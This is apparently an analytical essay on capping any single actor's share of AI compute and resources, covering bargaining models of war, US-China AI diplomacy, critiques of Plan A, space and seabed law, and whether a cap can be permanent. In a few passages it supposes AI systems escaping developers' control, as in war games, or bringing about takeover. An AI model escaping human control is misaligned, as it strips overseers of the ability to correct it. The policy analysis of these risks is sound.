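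War destroys things that both sides want, so in principle there is usually some division that both would prefer to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to agree on one. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which a rising power can promise to treat its rival fairly, but once it is stronger it may have no reason to keep the promise, and no court can force it to. A rival that foresees this may fight while it still has a chance of winning.

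Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 100 this year and 300 over all later years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of taking everything and loses 10 in the war, so each expects 190. If they wait, one state will have a 90% chance of winning any later war. The weaker state would then expect only 20 from fighting (10% of 300, less 10), so the stronger state need not offer it more. Even if the weaker state took this year's whole prize, waiting would bring it only 120. So it does better by attacking now, even though a lasting even split would give each state 200.

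Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) traced several apparently different causes of war to this mechanism. The danger comes from large, fast shifts in power. If the shift is slow, the rising state can compensate its rival along the way. In the example, the shift is so large and fast that this year's prize is too small to make up for what the rival will lose.

A cap could make the promise credible by removing the rising state's power to break it. If a later war would still be an even contest, the other state could count on at least 140 from the later years, and with half of this year's prize it would be no worse off than if it attacked. But the cap has to limit the leader before its lead is decisive. A leader that signs a 30% cap but keeps 60% of the world's compute until a review in five years can still break its promise.

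A leader whose advantage is temporary can also be in the position of a state about to weaken. The essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks people who want the United States to race what it would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. If it did nothing with the lead, China would catch up. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that a country in this position would have a pressing reason to destroy its competitors before it lost the advantage. Each side could then have a reason to strike early, so a cap that both trusted would have some value for the leader too.

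### The leader's price

Suppose a leader believes that it has a 60% chance of gaining everything in an AI race and a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. If it values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, it will give up the race only for a guaranteed share of at least 60%. It will settle for less if each further gain matters less to it than the one before. For example, if its utility is the square root of its share, the race has an expected utility of 0.6 × √1 = 0.6. A guaranteed 36% share is just as good, because √0.36 = 0.6.

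A leader would accept a smaller share if racing is dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developers lose control of their AI and everyone ends up with nothing, and that conflict destroys a fifth of whatever the winner gains. The linear leader would then accept as little as 43%, and the square-root leader as little as 23%.

| Leader's chance of winning if all goes well | Linear | Square root | Linear, with both costs | Square root, with both costs |
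|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 43% | 23% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 58% | 41% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 65% | 52% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 68% | 58% |

*Smallest certain share the leader would accept instead of racing*

Of these leaders, only the least confident would accept a 30% cap, and only if it had the square-root utility and took both costs seriously. Even that leader would refuse if it put its chance of winning above 68%. A real government might be more willing, because it cares about more than its share of compute. A country with 30% of the world's compute could keep its territory, its constitution and most of its prosperity. But a cap only sets a maximum, so a government that accepted one could still end up with less than 30%.

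Both sides can also be overconfident at once. If one state thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and the other thinks the race is even, two states with linear utility would together demand 130% of the total, which no division could satisfy. Two states with square-root utility would want 64% and 25%, which leaves room for a deal. Something like this may be happening now. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably believe time is on their side, while many Americans expect their own lead to last.

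### Would a leader join the flexHEG agreement?

Aarne and Petrie model the decision to join an agreement as another round of the game they use for cheating, in which the agreement holds as long as *U*(1 − *d*)*p* < 1. When deciding whether to join, the leader starts with a higher *p*, its chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe.

In their example, they set *U*, the value of winning relative to keeping the agreement, at no more than 1.5. *U* would be near 1 for a state that cared little about gaining more. For a state that valued each additional unit of territory and resources equally, it would be between 2 and 10, depending on how much the state could get under the agreement. They set *d*, the risk of catastrophe, at 10% or more, partly because the median respondent in a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.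 That estimate allowed for the possibility that states would cooperate, so the risk should be higher if they don't.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that, given plausible values, a state with an 80% chance of winning might still have reason to join. At *U* = 1.5 and *d* = 10%, it would not, because staying out would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 times as much as the agreement. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%, or if concessions from the other side made the agreement at least 8% more valuable to it. Aarne and Petrie suggest such concessions, but if the leader has to give up its advantage before receiving them, it faces the commitment problem itself, because it has to trust the other side to keep its promise.

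A leader would be less willing to accept a strict share cap than the agreement in the model, which keeps the current rough balance of power. For a state with square-root utility, gaining everything is 1.5 times as good as keeping 44% but 1.83 times as good as keeping 30%. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, this state would therefore refuse a 30% cap if it thought its chance of winning was above 61%. A state with linear utility would refuse if it thought its chance was above 33%.

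The model also omits much that would matter in practice. It gives defeat by a rival the same value as a catastrophe that destroys both, though most governments would rather lose to other people than be wiped out by machines. Aarne and Petrie accept that this makes racing look somewhat less tempting than it is, particularly when the risk of catastrophe is low. They also treat cheating as all or nothing and assume any detected breach ends the agreement. A leader far enough ahead could reduce *d* by using part of its lead to work on safety, but the model leaves out this option.

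The appendix also misstates the level of risk above which nobody would cheat, however sure they were of winning. It gives 1/*U*, but the inequality implies 1 − 1/*U*. At *U* = 1.5, the threshold is 33% rather than 67%, so a smaller fear of catastrophe would be enough to sustain the agreement.

### Bargaining before anyone knows who will lead

States give up the least by accepting a cap when nobody knows who will be ahead. Suppose four states have an equal chance of winning everything. For a state with square-root utility, a 25% chance of everything is worth no more than a certain 6.25%, so all four would sign a treaty that gave each of them a quarter. States with linear utility would sign too if racing carried any risk of catastrophe. If one of the four then discovers that its chance is really 85%, it would need about 72% to sign, assuming square-root utility, and would now lose by accepting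 a quarter.

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan made a general version of this argument in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). People find it easier to agree on a constitution than on how to divide today's budget, because they cannot tell how a lasting rule will affect them. The same uncertainty would make a permanent cap somewhat easier to accept, since the country that leads now might be far behind in 50 years and glad of the protection. But a government that expects AI to make its lead permanent would see little need for that protection.

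Much of the uncertainty about which country will lead in AI has already gone, because so much of the world's compute is in the United States. There is more uncertainty about who within the leading country would control AI. Kokotajlo points out that even a president who hoped to rule through AI would have to worry about AI company executives, or about losing office and seeing someone else take control. Ordinary citizens, soldiers and most employees of AI companies could be almost certain that they would not be in charge. The people with the most to lose from a cap may therefore be a very small part of the country that would have to accept it, though some of them would help negotiate it.

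OpenAI made a promise in this spirit in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, typically meaning it had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Few people could have said in 2018 who would lead, so OpenAI gave up little by making the promise. It also kept the right to judge whether a rival deserved its help. The charter was still on the company's website in 2025, but OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause, and probably no one could enforce it. Keeping the promise would also have worked against a share cap, because it would have ended the race by combining the two leading projects and so concentrating power.

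In 2019 OpenAI set another limit on itself by capping its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round. Anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. The company removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. He may have been right about the market, but the episode shows that a limit gives outsiders little assurance if the party it binds can help to remove it.

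### The case for staying ahead

Some people close to the frontier of AI think the United States should widen its lead rather than give it up. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by tightening export controls, blocking Chinese companies' access to smuggled chips and data centres abroad, and stopping them from training models on the outputs of American ones. The paper cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, or about 92% of the two countries' combined total.

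The argument against a cap starts from the same fear as the argument for one, that rulers with AI would no longer need people's cooperation. Anthropic says the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and to monitor ethnic minorities in Xinjiang. It adds that a close race would pressure companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments afraid to regulate. A cap that raised China's share would therefore have a drawback missing from the bargaining examples, which don't account for what each side would do with its power.

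Anthropic also expects a large lead to make talks with China on AI safety more productive by giving the United States leverage. This may be true of talks about China's conduct. But a large lead could make it harder to agree on limits on the United States, because a more confident leader demands more in return for accepting a limit. In the table, raising confidence from 60% to 95% multiplies what the square-root leader demands by two and a half. The paper also proposes no way to assure China about how the United States would use its lead. A sovereignty guarantee, in which the leader promises not to threaten others' security, might help, but only if China could believe it. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its estimates carefully but doesn't refute the argument.

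OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, say they want no single winner, but neither their November 2026 proposals nor those of Anthropic's chief executive would make whoever is ahead give up any compute.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejects binding international limits. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In September he had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

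The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next meeting due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Before the Shenzhen summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release.

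Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Nothing they had announced by late November would limit how much compute either country may hold.

The Carnegie Endowment favors talks about extreme risks that neither government can contain alone over a grand bargain to end the two countries' AI rivalry, which it calls neither realistic nor desirable. It thinks these talks have a better chance than earlier rounds because China has begun to invest more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and one of Anthropic's founders called the results similar to his company's. Such talks might build the trust that a cap would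 need, but they can succeed without either side giving up any power.

### Does Plan A ask too much of Washington?

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the most detailed attempt to describe a bargain that the United States and China could both accept. Friedman objects that it attracts China with concessions that Washington would refuse: access to American algorithms, time for Chinese companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would also fail, because Beijing would see it as containment. Better verification would not make either deal acceptable, because it only shows whether a state is keeping its side.

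Forethought also worries about what would happen if the deal collapsed. By 2040 China would have closed most of the gap in compute and would know the best algorithms. If a race then began, China would have a much better chance of winning than it has today, and Forethought thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. The project's own analysis, as Friedman reports it, gives the agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Forethought still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance, but it would like versions that stay closer to the current balance.

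*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to another critic of the plan, argues that China would sign because its present prospects are terrible and its leaders will realise this as AI improves and the United States stays ahead. It adds that any race after the deal would be easier to manage because the two countries would already have the machinery to slow down together. Friedman doubts that this realisation would lead China to sign, because its leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under an international regime that exposes their research and constrains their army.

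The reply to Krier explains China's motives better than America's. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo offers American leaders three reasons to agree: they could lose control of their own AI, someone else at home could use it to seize power, and frightened rivals could start a world war. He concedes that the United States is probably the less willing side because it leads. He says the plan's authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

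Kokotajlo also suggests a limit that America could adopt without waiting for China. He estimates that leading AI companies use perhaps half of their compute for research and training, and would cap that share at 20%, with the rest going to customers. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% or 50%. He thinks China would gain only a little ground, because so much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. Anthropic agrees that Chinese developers depend heavily on American work, but concludes that the United States should cut off the copying and lengthen its lead. If both are right about the dependence, a leader can slow down and lose less ground than it fears, provided that it hasn't first made its rivals self-sufficient.

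Friedman would begin with narrower obligations, such as mutual notice of certain activities, limited inspections and some relief from export controls in return for compliance. Each side could reverse its concessions, so neither would have to risk much on the other's promises. This approach suits a slow shift in power, but if AI shifted power within a year or two, as Powell warns, small steps might not add up to a binding limit before one side no longer needed to accept it. In the roughly 100 war games that Kokotajlo's group has run, the United States and China quite often agreed to drastic measures such as unplugging their data centres, but usually only after a superintelligent AI had escaped control.

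## Should the cap apply to resources in space?

If a cap covered only resources on Earth, a leader could escape it by building in space. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, some two billion times what reaches Earth, so one millionth of its output is about 2,000 times all the sunlight Earth receives. An actor that ran AI on this much energy would be far more powerful than everyone on Earth, even if inspectors there recorded its share as zero.

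The actor could start small. Suppose it has 1% of the world's industry, all in space, and doubles it every year while everyone else's grows by 3.5%. After *t* years, it has 2ᵗ units for every 99 × 1.035ᵗ held by the rest. Its share passes a 30% cap in under six years, half the total in about seven, and 99% in about 14. If its industry doubled only every two years, it would take about 15 years to reach half.

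### Could one actor outgrow the rest of the world?

Growth this fast requires self-replicating industry: robots, mines and factories that can build more of themselves with almost no human labour. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson estimates that this industry might double in size about once a year after AGI. He calls the essay speculative and notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

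Davidson first considers growth on Earth. If output can buy more AI workers and robots, which produce more output, growth may keep accelerating. He models this as *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is initial output and *k* is a constant. Under this formula, larger economies grow faster. If two separate blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output, the larger bloc's share reaches 67% when its output has doubled and 86% when its output has grown tenfold.

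A country with a quarter of world output could not do this alone, because the others could trade among themselves and form the larger bloc. It would need more than half of world output, and would probably grow more slowly for a while as it replaced imports such as chip-making machinery. It would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which Davidson considers the strongest objection. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, and most of the world's factories are outside the United States. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects fewer leaks, because AI systems would do the secret work and no human employees would know enough to pass it on.

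Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but he does not rule it out. In his example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before its rivals catch up. If the machinery doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion by the end, compared with about $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. He would bet against such rapid doubling immediately after AGI, though he later added that it was more plausible after a burst of AI-driven software progress.

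Space could make a temporary lead permanent. On Earth, a leader's technology would eventually approach its physical limits, and others could catch up. But if a leader with 90% of world output reached the solar system's resources and took 90% of them, the others would have nothing comparable left to take. William MacAskill makes the same argument in an essay for Forethought. He expects "seizers keepers" to decide ownership unless governments agree otherwise.

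A leader might also take more than its existing share. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines a country or company that spends $500 million on solar collectors, then uses their power to mine asteroids and make more collectors. The post estimates that a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The first mover could also build closer to the Sun and shade the rival's collectors.

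These figures rest on assumptions about technology that does not exist. One reader of the post says today's work on manufacturing in space is as far from that technology as a medieval blacksmith was from a modern gigafactory. Davidson suggests in the comments that growth on Earth might give one actor a decisive advantage before space mattered. That objection would be weaker if a cap worked on Earth, because a leader that had reached its limit there would have a strong reason to expand into space.

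### What space law leaves open

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds all the major space powers, bars countries from appropriating outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. It also lets every country explore and use space freely, and makes governments responsible for what their companies do there.

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers material once it has been dug up. Supporters of mining compare it to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch. Critics reply that a company that removes all the ice from a lunar crater has in effect appropriated the crater. The United States sided with supporters in a 2015 law that lets its citizens own and sell the space resources they extract. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws.

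The Artemis Accords also state that extraction is not in itself national appropriation. The United States and seven partners signed them in 2020, and more than 50 countries have now joined, but not China or Russia. The accords are not legally binding. By contrast, the Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon and the solar system's other bodies the common heritage of mankind, and commits its parties to set up an international regime for their resources once mining is about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

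None of these agreements limits how much one actor may extract. The law on sunlight is even less clear, because a collector orbiting the Sun occupies no celestial body and takes only energy that would otherwise escape. According to the forum post, seizing power with a vast array of collectors would be entirely legal today. A rival government could argue that an array large enough to shut others out amounts to appropriation by use, but no court has ruled on this.

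### The seabed precedent

The law of the sea contains a share cap on a commons. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind and puts the International Seabed Authority in charge of its minerals. Annex III, Article 6, reproduced in the Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025), limits how much of this seabed one country may hold for mining polymetallic nodules (lumps of metal-rich rock).

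Two limits apply to a country's holdings on the international seabed. Around any new site, a country may hold no more than 30% of a circle of 400,000 square kilometres, which is 120,000 square kilometres. Worldwide, a country that already holds 2% of the available seabed may not get more. The local limit is much tighter. A typical contract to explore for nodules covers 75,000 square kilometres, so two side by side would break it, while 2% of the international seabed is nearly 4 million square kilometres, an area bigger than India.

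A cap in space could copy one feature of the worldwide seabed limit. Like the CFE Treaty's sufficiency rule, that limit is a percentage of a fixed total, here all the available seabed, so the first country to arrive does not start with 100%.

The aggregation rule is weaker because it counts holdings by the country that sponsors the miner, so a company can spread its sites among several sponsors. A consortium's site is divided proportionally among its sponsors. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has held exploration contracts through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. Those sites were in areas reserved for developing countries, where the limits do not apply, but the same arrangement could work elsewhere.

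The Authority may also approve a site above either limit if it decides that the country would not monopolise seabed mining or shut others out. Both limits are still in force. A 1994 agreement, which rich countries had demanded before they would join, removed the convention's limits on production and its compulsory transfer of technology but kept the anti-monopoly rules. These rules have been tested little, because the Authority had not adopted regulations for commercial mining as of 2025. The United States has never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law.

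### Three designs for a cap in space

The simplest design would follow the seabed rules and cap claims. Each actor would register the asteroids or orbits it wanted, up to a maximum share. A register is easy to check, but the effect of the cap depends heavily on the unit used to measure shares. Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, has more than a third of the belt's mass, so an actor that held only Ceres, out of more than a million asteroids, would break a 30% cap by mass. A cap on claims would also miss anyone who used a resource without claiming it, such as an actor collecting solar energy.

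Capping resources in use would close that gap, since the energy an actor collects is a better guide to its power than a claim it has never developed. But if the cap counted space separately, the first actor to build anything there would have 100% of the resources in use and immediately breach the cap. The cap would therefore have to count energy use on Earth and in space together. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts. If the leading actor used 5 of them and everyone else's use stayed at 15, a 30% cap would let the leader grow to 6.4 terawatts, which is about one part in 60 trillion of the Sun's output.

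The last design would divide the resources before anyone could reach them. In the seabed convention's version, a company that applies for a site must propose an area large enough for two mines, split it into halves of equal estimated value and hand over its survey data. The Authority then chooses one half to reserve for itself or for developing countries. The applicant has good reason to divide the area fairly, because it does not know which half it will keep.

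Satellite regulators also divide some resources in advance. Since 1988, an International Telecommunication Union plan has reserved at least one position in geostationary orbit, in certain frequency bands, for every member country, including those with no satellites.

Dividing the Sun's output equally would give each person now alive an amount equal to about a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A leader could therefore give up most of the Sun's output and still have more than it could use for a very long time. But MacAskill admits that he has no good answers to several questions that any division would have to settle: whether future people and digital minds should get shares, how much to leave untouched, and what owners may do with their portion.

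Equal ownership would not keep power equal if owners could lease out their shares. If 100 countries each owned 1% and 60 of them leased their shares to the leading country, that country would control 61%. Dividing resources in advance would therefore work best with a cap on use, which would count leased energy as the user's.

Whichever design the parties chose, they would also have to protect access to space. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that the first project to build superintelligence might seize resources in space and block others from following. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers one method, in which an actor already established in space fills Earth's orbit with debris to make launches through it prohibitively difficult. Other countries would then be unable to reach the shares they owned.

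### Would a cap waste what nobody else can reach?

One objection to the cap on use is that if only one actor can collect the Sun's energy, stopping that actor doesn't give anyone else more, and the uncollected energy is lost for good. On Earth, by contrast, if the cap stops a company from buying a chip, someone else can buy it.

However, an actor that used the energy to run billions of times as many AI systems as everyone else could dominate other people without taking anything they owned. Whether preventing this is worth the wasted energy depends on how long the waste lasts. The Sun should shine for about another five billion years, so a ten-year delay while others caught up would waste about two billionths of its remaining output. Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a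 delay of more than ten million years.

The objection is much stronger against a cap that would hold the leader back forever if the others never chose to expand. Dividing the resources in advance would largely answer it. The leader could then collect energy on the others' behalf and pay them for it, as long as the others controlled enough of the output to keep the leader under the cap. The parties could also exempt small projects. MacAskill suggests restrictions that take effect only once a rapid acceleration of AI has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

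Daniel Deudney, whose theory of mutual restraint in *Bounding Power* offered a way to enforce a cap without a ruler, doubts that people should settle space at all. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he says that missiles passing through space have already made nuclear war more likely. He argues that colonies would add fights over resources, wars between worlds, and perhaps totalitarian rule or descendants hostile to humanity. Anyone who could steer an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it. *An Inflection Point for Space*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, quotes his warning that war in orbit would take place in "the utility room of our crowded planetary apartment building", because the planet's communications depend on satellites there.

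Deudney would keep scientific missions, defences against asteroids and satellites that monitor arms agreements, but would give up colonies, asteroid mining and large structures in space. This amounts to a level cap of zero on the activities he would give up. A cap of zero would be easier to verify than a percentage, since any large structure would be a breach. It also covers a danger that a share cap misses, because an actor with a tiny share of the solar system's resources might still redirect an asteroid.

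In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford (2022) accepts that an anarchic expansion would be very dangerous, but replies that the underlying problem is anarchy between states, which people must solve on Earth anyway. He proposes starting with a stronger United Nations or a World Space Agency, and eventually forming a federal government for Earth and its colonies. Deudney thinks humans are unlikely to build institutions good enough for the task. A cap on shares would need many of the same institutions, so if Deudney is right about them, a ban is safer, though it would also need enforcement.

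### Beyond the solar system

Distance within the solar system is inconvenient but manageable, since a signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars and about four hours to reach Neptune. The forum post suggests that a builder could hide thin collectors by turning them edge-on to Earth or working on the far side of the Sun, though it gives this only about a 20% chance of success. Inspectors could place telescopes elsewhere in the solar system to look for waste heat, just as satellites could look for heat from a hidden data centre.

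The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light-years away. An inspector on Earth checking a colony's compliance with the cap there would see the colony as it was 4.2 years earlier. If the colony's industry doubled every year, that industry would already be 18 times as large as it appeared. A fleet sent at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 42 years to arrive. Nautilus' *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* compares a government enforcing rules over such distances to police who arrive three weeks after a robbery.

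The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that if even one colony breaks away and keeps expanding, it can undo control over all the others. This risk grows as colonies multiply and spread. He expects a future world government to be tempted to ban settlement of other stars.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled what might happen without any such control. He assumed that each star belongs to whoever reaches it first, partly because property rights seem hard to enforce against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. If a colony launches *N* ships, and on average one in *A* survives to settle, the colony founds *N*/*A* new colonies. As long as that number is above one at the frontier, some settlers can spend the surplus on speed and pull ahead. Over many generations, only those who spend everything on speed remain at the frontier,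 and on average only one of the ships each colony launches succeeds.

Under these conditions a cap could make matters worse, because actors that ignored it would outpace those that obeyed it and settle the frontier. Hanson's result depends on many short hops, which give selection time to work. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts this with settlement by long-range probes, which would involve few generations and might lead to different strategies.

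Governments would therefore have their best chance of controlling a ship before it left. MacAskill suggests that any new space law require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, perhaps with an exception for verified scientific missions. Inspectors might notice a large colony ship, since accelerating 1,000 tonnes to a tenth of the speed of light takes more energy than the world now uses in eight months. But a 30-kilogram probe might be enough if it could build a colony from local materials, and accelerating it to the same speed would take at least about 3,750 gigawatt-hours. The world uses that much in about 11 minutes, and a one-gigawatt power station could supply it in about five months.

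## Should the cap be permanent, and who could change it?

The cap may need to be permanent because a lapse of even a few months might defeat it for good. In that time an actor could launch a small probe toward another star, and no government could recall it. But if the drafters chose the wrong number or the wrong measure, nobody could correct a permanent cap. There is also some doubt about whether any rule can last permanently.

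### Could AI make a rule last?

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton put the life expectancy of a national constitution at about 19 years, or a failure rate of roughly 5% a year. A cap would need a failure rate of about 0.01% a year, some 500 times lower, to have a 90% chance of surviving for a thousand years.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could make rules this durable. They think institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Written rules become unclear over time because nobody can ask the drafters about cases they didn't foresee. Part of their argument is that an AI system that had discussed a rule with its drafters at length could go into storage, and later generations could consult it. Error-correcting codes would keep the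 digital copies accurate, and copies in many places would survive any local disaster.

AI could also replace the officials whose own aims make institutions drift. The AI systems might also drift as they learn, so the institution could start a fresh copy of the original to judge each new question. It could also put the question to many copies with different experiences and take the majority answer, which would remove random errors but not errors that all the copies shared. AI systems loyal to the institution could outnumber and watch anyone who might want to overthrow it.

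The argument depends on three conditions. AI must be able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Developers must be able to give AI systems the intended goals reliably, which they cannot yet do. States with a large majority of the world's economic and military power must agree to set up and arm the institution. Finnveden and colleagues are more confident about preserving information and defending the institution than about keeping the AI systems faithful. They claim that such stability is feasible, but not that it is likely.

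The condition about power is awkward for a share cap, because the cap is supposed to prevent any institution from dominating everyone else. Rival states might jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise between them, and give those systems enough force to uphold it. A cap enforced this way could last a very long time, but its enforcer would be exempt from it. Finnveden and colleagues think stability might also arise with less effort, so dominance may not be necessary. But their detailed argument does not show that several roughly equal powers could preserve a rule for as long as a dominant institution could.

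### How unamendable clauses fail

Constitutional law offers the most experience with rules meant to be unchangeable. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, adopted in 1949 after the Nazi dictatorship, forbids any amendment that would affect the principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, or the country's division into federal states. *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017) found unamendable clauses in 17% of the constitutions enacted from 1789 to 1944, 27% of those from 1945 to 1988, and 53% of those from 1989 to 2013. In some countries, including India, Brazil and Turkey, courts may strike down an amendment that violates protected principles.

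One way around an unamendable clause is to repeal the clause itself. Roznai (2014) points out that most of these clauses protect other parts of the constitution but not themselves, and that in practice legislatures can amend them. Portugal's 1976 constitution protected collective ownership of the main means of production against amendment, until parliament removed that principle from the protected list in 1989.

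Courts can also weaken a clause by interpreting it. In 1970 Germany's Constitutional Court read Article 79(3) narrowly and upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that let the authorities tap people's phones without telling them or getting court review. In Honduras, an unamendable provision barred presidents from serving again. The Supreme Court set the ban aside in 2015, and the sitting president won another term in 2017. That case is especially relevant to a cap because the ban limited one person's power.

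A country can also replace its whole constitution. Roznai distinguishes the people's power to make a constitution from the power to amend it, which the people delegate to a body such as a parliament. On his account, an unamendable clause binds that body but not the people. The French constitution of 1791 ruled out amendments for ten years, but the monarchy it established fell in 1792.

An international cap would be easier to undo in one respect, because international law lets the parties to a treaty end it at any time if they all agree, even if they meant it to last forever. An unamendable cap could therefore stop one state, or a majority of states, from changing the rule, but not all of them acting together. If the four largest powers were the only parties, they could abolish the cap and divide the world among themselves.

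### The case for permanence

A cap with a fixed end date gives everyone a reason to prepare for that date. States could lawfully build power stations and chip factories and wait for the cap to expire, much as Britain began building two battleships the day after the Washington Treaty ended.

An end date may also weaken the cap long before that date arrives. Suppose each year under the cap is worth one unit more to a state than a year of racing, and the first state to break the cap makes a one-off gain of three units. A state then benefits from breaking the cap once fewer than three years remain. A rival that foresees this will want to break it slightly earlier, and by the same reasoning the agreement can unravel back to the start. If the cap has no end date but a 5% chance of collapsing each year, a state can expect it to last about 20 more years and would lose more than it gained by breaking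 it.

This favours a cap with no expiry date, but not necessarily an unchangeable one. In the example, keeping the cap is worthwhile unless the yearly chance of collapse exceeds a third. A procedure for amending the cap could lower that chance, since states that can correct a bad rule have less reason to abandon it.

The better argument for permanence is that one lapse could be irreversible. A legislature that lets a tax law expire by accident can pass it again, but if a cap lapsed and one actor became dominant, restoring the cap would require that actor's consent. If the parties had to renew the cap every ten years, with a 95% chance of succeeding each time, the chance of it surviving ten renewals without a lapse would be about 60%.

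The best-known temporary proposals tie their limits to progress on safety rather than just setting an end date. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would delay superintelligence until developers could build it safely. A share cap could similarly end once no actor could dominate the rest without it, but the parties would struggle to test this while the cap was in force.

### The case against permanence

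The drafters would be guessing at the number, because the right one depends on how well the other actors can join forces in time. Weapons that favour surprise attack would require a lower cap, while better defences could make 30% needlessly strict. The measure could also become obsolete, for example if a new kind of hardware fell outside the definition of compute. The treaty's list of actors could go out of date too, as the CFE Treaty's two groups of states did.

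Permanence can also protect an injustice. In March 1861 the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it moot. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* warns that an unamendable clause can block a change even when parliament agrees on it and the public strongly supports it.

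A permanent cap might freeze today's unequal distribution of wealth and power. Under a 30% cap, for example, three actors could hold 30% each and a fourth the remaining 10% forever, leaving nothing for anyone else. The risk is greater if the agreement also gives each actor a right to what it holds.

*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to how the epilogue of Plan A distributes resources in space. People receive tradable claims to these resources, so those who were rich before AGI end up with far more than others. Everyone would be rich by today's standards, but the post argues that the gap would still matter because energy can extend life as well as provide luxuries. Someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. Expecting shares to be frozen would also encourage people to grab what they could beforehand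 and to oppose safety measures that might delay them.

The post's preferred remedies are to forbid the sale of these claims or to leave most resources unallocated. For example, governments might distribute everything within 1,000 light-years of Earth now and let later generations decide about each further shell. That first sphere has a thousandth of the volume of one that extends 10,000 light-years. One reader objected that people could clone themselves to win a larger share in later rounds. The author replied that clones could count as one entity. That aggregation rule would also have to last for millennia.

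### Would a cap protect dictators?

In August 2026 one reader of Plan A raised a different worry, that a deal with China might give an autocracy power forever. If the deal guaranteed each country a portion of space and let it do as it liked there, a dictator might eventually have arbitrary power over as many as 10⁵² people. The reader accepted that a dictator might not use the resources to harm anyone, and had no better plan.

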